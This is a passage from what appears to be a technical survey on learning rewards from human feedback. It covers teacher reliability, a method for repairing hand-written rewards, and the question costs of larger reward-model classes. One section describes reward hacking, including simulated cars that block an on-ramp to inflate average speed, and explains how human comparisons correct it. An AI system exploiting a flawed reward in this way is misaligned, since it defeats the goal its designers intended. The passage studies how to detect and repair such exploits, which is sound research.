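In the main test, the learner recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. Over 20 versions of the task with 1,000 steps each, it earned more reward than learners that asked questions only during the first 50, 100 or 200 steps. When it could not choose which professor to ask, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

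A less reliable teacher can be more informative. A nearly perfect one always picks the better paper, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A teacher with β = 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time when the difference is 1 and 82 percent when it is 3, so a few dozen answers reveal the size of the difference. The unreliable professor in this test had a β of 0.01 and would pick the better paper 50.2 and 50.7 percent of the time. Telling those rates apart would take about 40,000 answers.

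The model gives all teachers the same values, so it cannot represent real disagreement. Suppose most teachers prefer A to B, but one consistently prefers B. Since β cannot be negative, the best fit for that teacher is zero, and the learner ignores their answers as if they were random. Asking that teacher the same question repeatedly would reveal the mistake.

### Repairing a reward where training exploits it

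*Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward and adds a neural network that learns corrections to it. The method trains a system on the current reward, asks people to compare its behavior with that of a reference system, updates the corrections and repeats. It favors lowering the reward of rejected behavior over raising the reward of preferred behavior, because hand-written rewards usually go wrong by scoring something too highly.

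The method was tested on four simulated problems: pandemic policy, insulin dosing, highway traffic and a small world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic problem, the original reward was average speed, and the trained cars blocked an on-ramp to keep other vehicles off the highway. With simulated answers, the method matched or outperformed every alternative on all four problems. After only two updates, it beat them all except on the traffic problem, where one alternative did equally well. On the insulin problem, though, training much longer on the repaired reward made the results worse.

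For rewards that are linear in d features of the whole behavior, a version of the method has regret of order d√T over T rounds, like Saha and Gopalan's dueling algorithm. The tests used a simpler version without this guarantee. Each correction applies to a single step, so it cannot express an objection that depends on earlier events unless the system's record of its current state includes those events.

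This approach finds some rare errors that a random audit would miss. If the reward is much too high for a rare behavior, training makes that behavior common, and people soon see it in the comparisons. The approach misses errors where the reward for a rare option is too low, as with the one ideal funeral text, because training doesn't make that option more likely to appear.

### A larger class needs more questions

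Adding features to a class can lower ε but cannot raise it. However, estimating each additional weight requires more answers. After n answers, each weight adds about 1/(2n) to the average penalty for wrong predictions, on top of any lasting penalty from misfit.

Suppose patients have eight features and a person's values include one interaction between two of them. Leaving out this interaction increases the loss by 0.02 per answer. The learner could use the plain weighted sum, add the right interaction, or add all 28 pairwise interactions.

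| Model | Weights | Penalty after 50 answers | After 500 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Right interaction added | 9 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| All interactions added | 36 | 0.360 | 0.036 | 0.004 |

The figures for 50 answers are rough, but the order is clear. Adding the right interaction helps after about 25 answers, while adding all 28 interactions helps only after about 700. At 60 questions per session, as in one of the kidney surveys, 700 answers would take a person about 12 sessions. Asking what is missing can therefore take far fewer questions than adding every interaction and using the answers to work out which ones matter.

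Worst-case guarantees involve the same trade-off. The error that a learner can guarantee with a manageable number of questions is of order ε√d. Going from 8 weights to 36 slightly more than doubles √d, so the guarantee improves only if ε falls by more than half. Xie and colleagues' bound on the number of questions also grows with the size of the class, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of comparisons for which the class can reproduce every possible pattern of answers.

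A larger class of reward models also makes misfit harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues point out that a very flexible class may always contain some reward that fits the answers so far. A weighted sum with 36 weights can fit any answers to 36 sufficiently different questions, so those answers cannot reveal a misfit. A large neural network can fit far more. The learner should therefore predict each audit answer before using it to update the fit, because a flexible model can fit almost any answer afterward.
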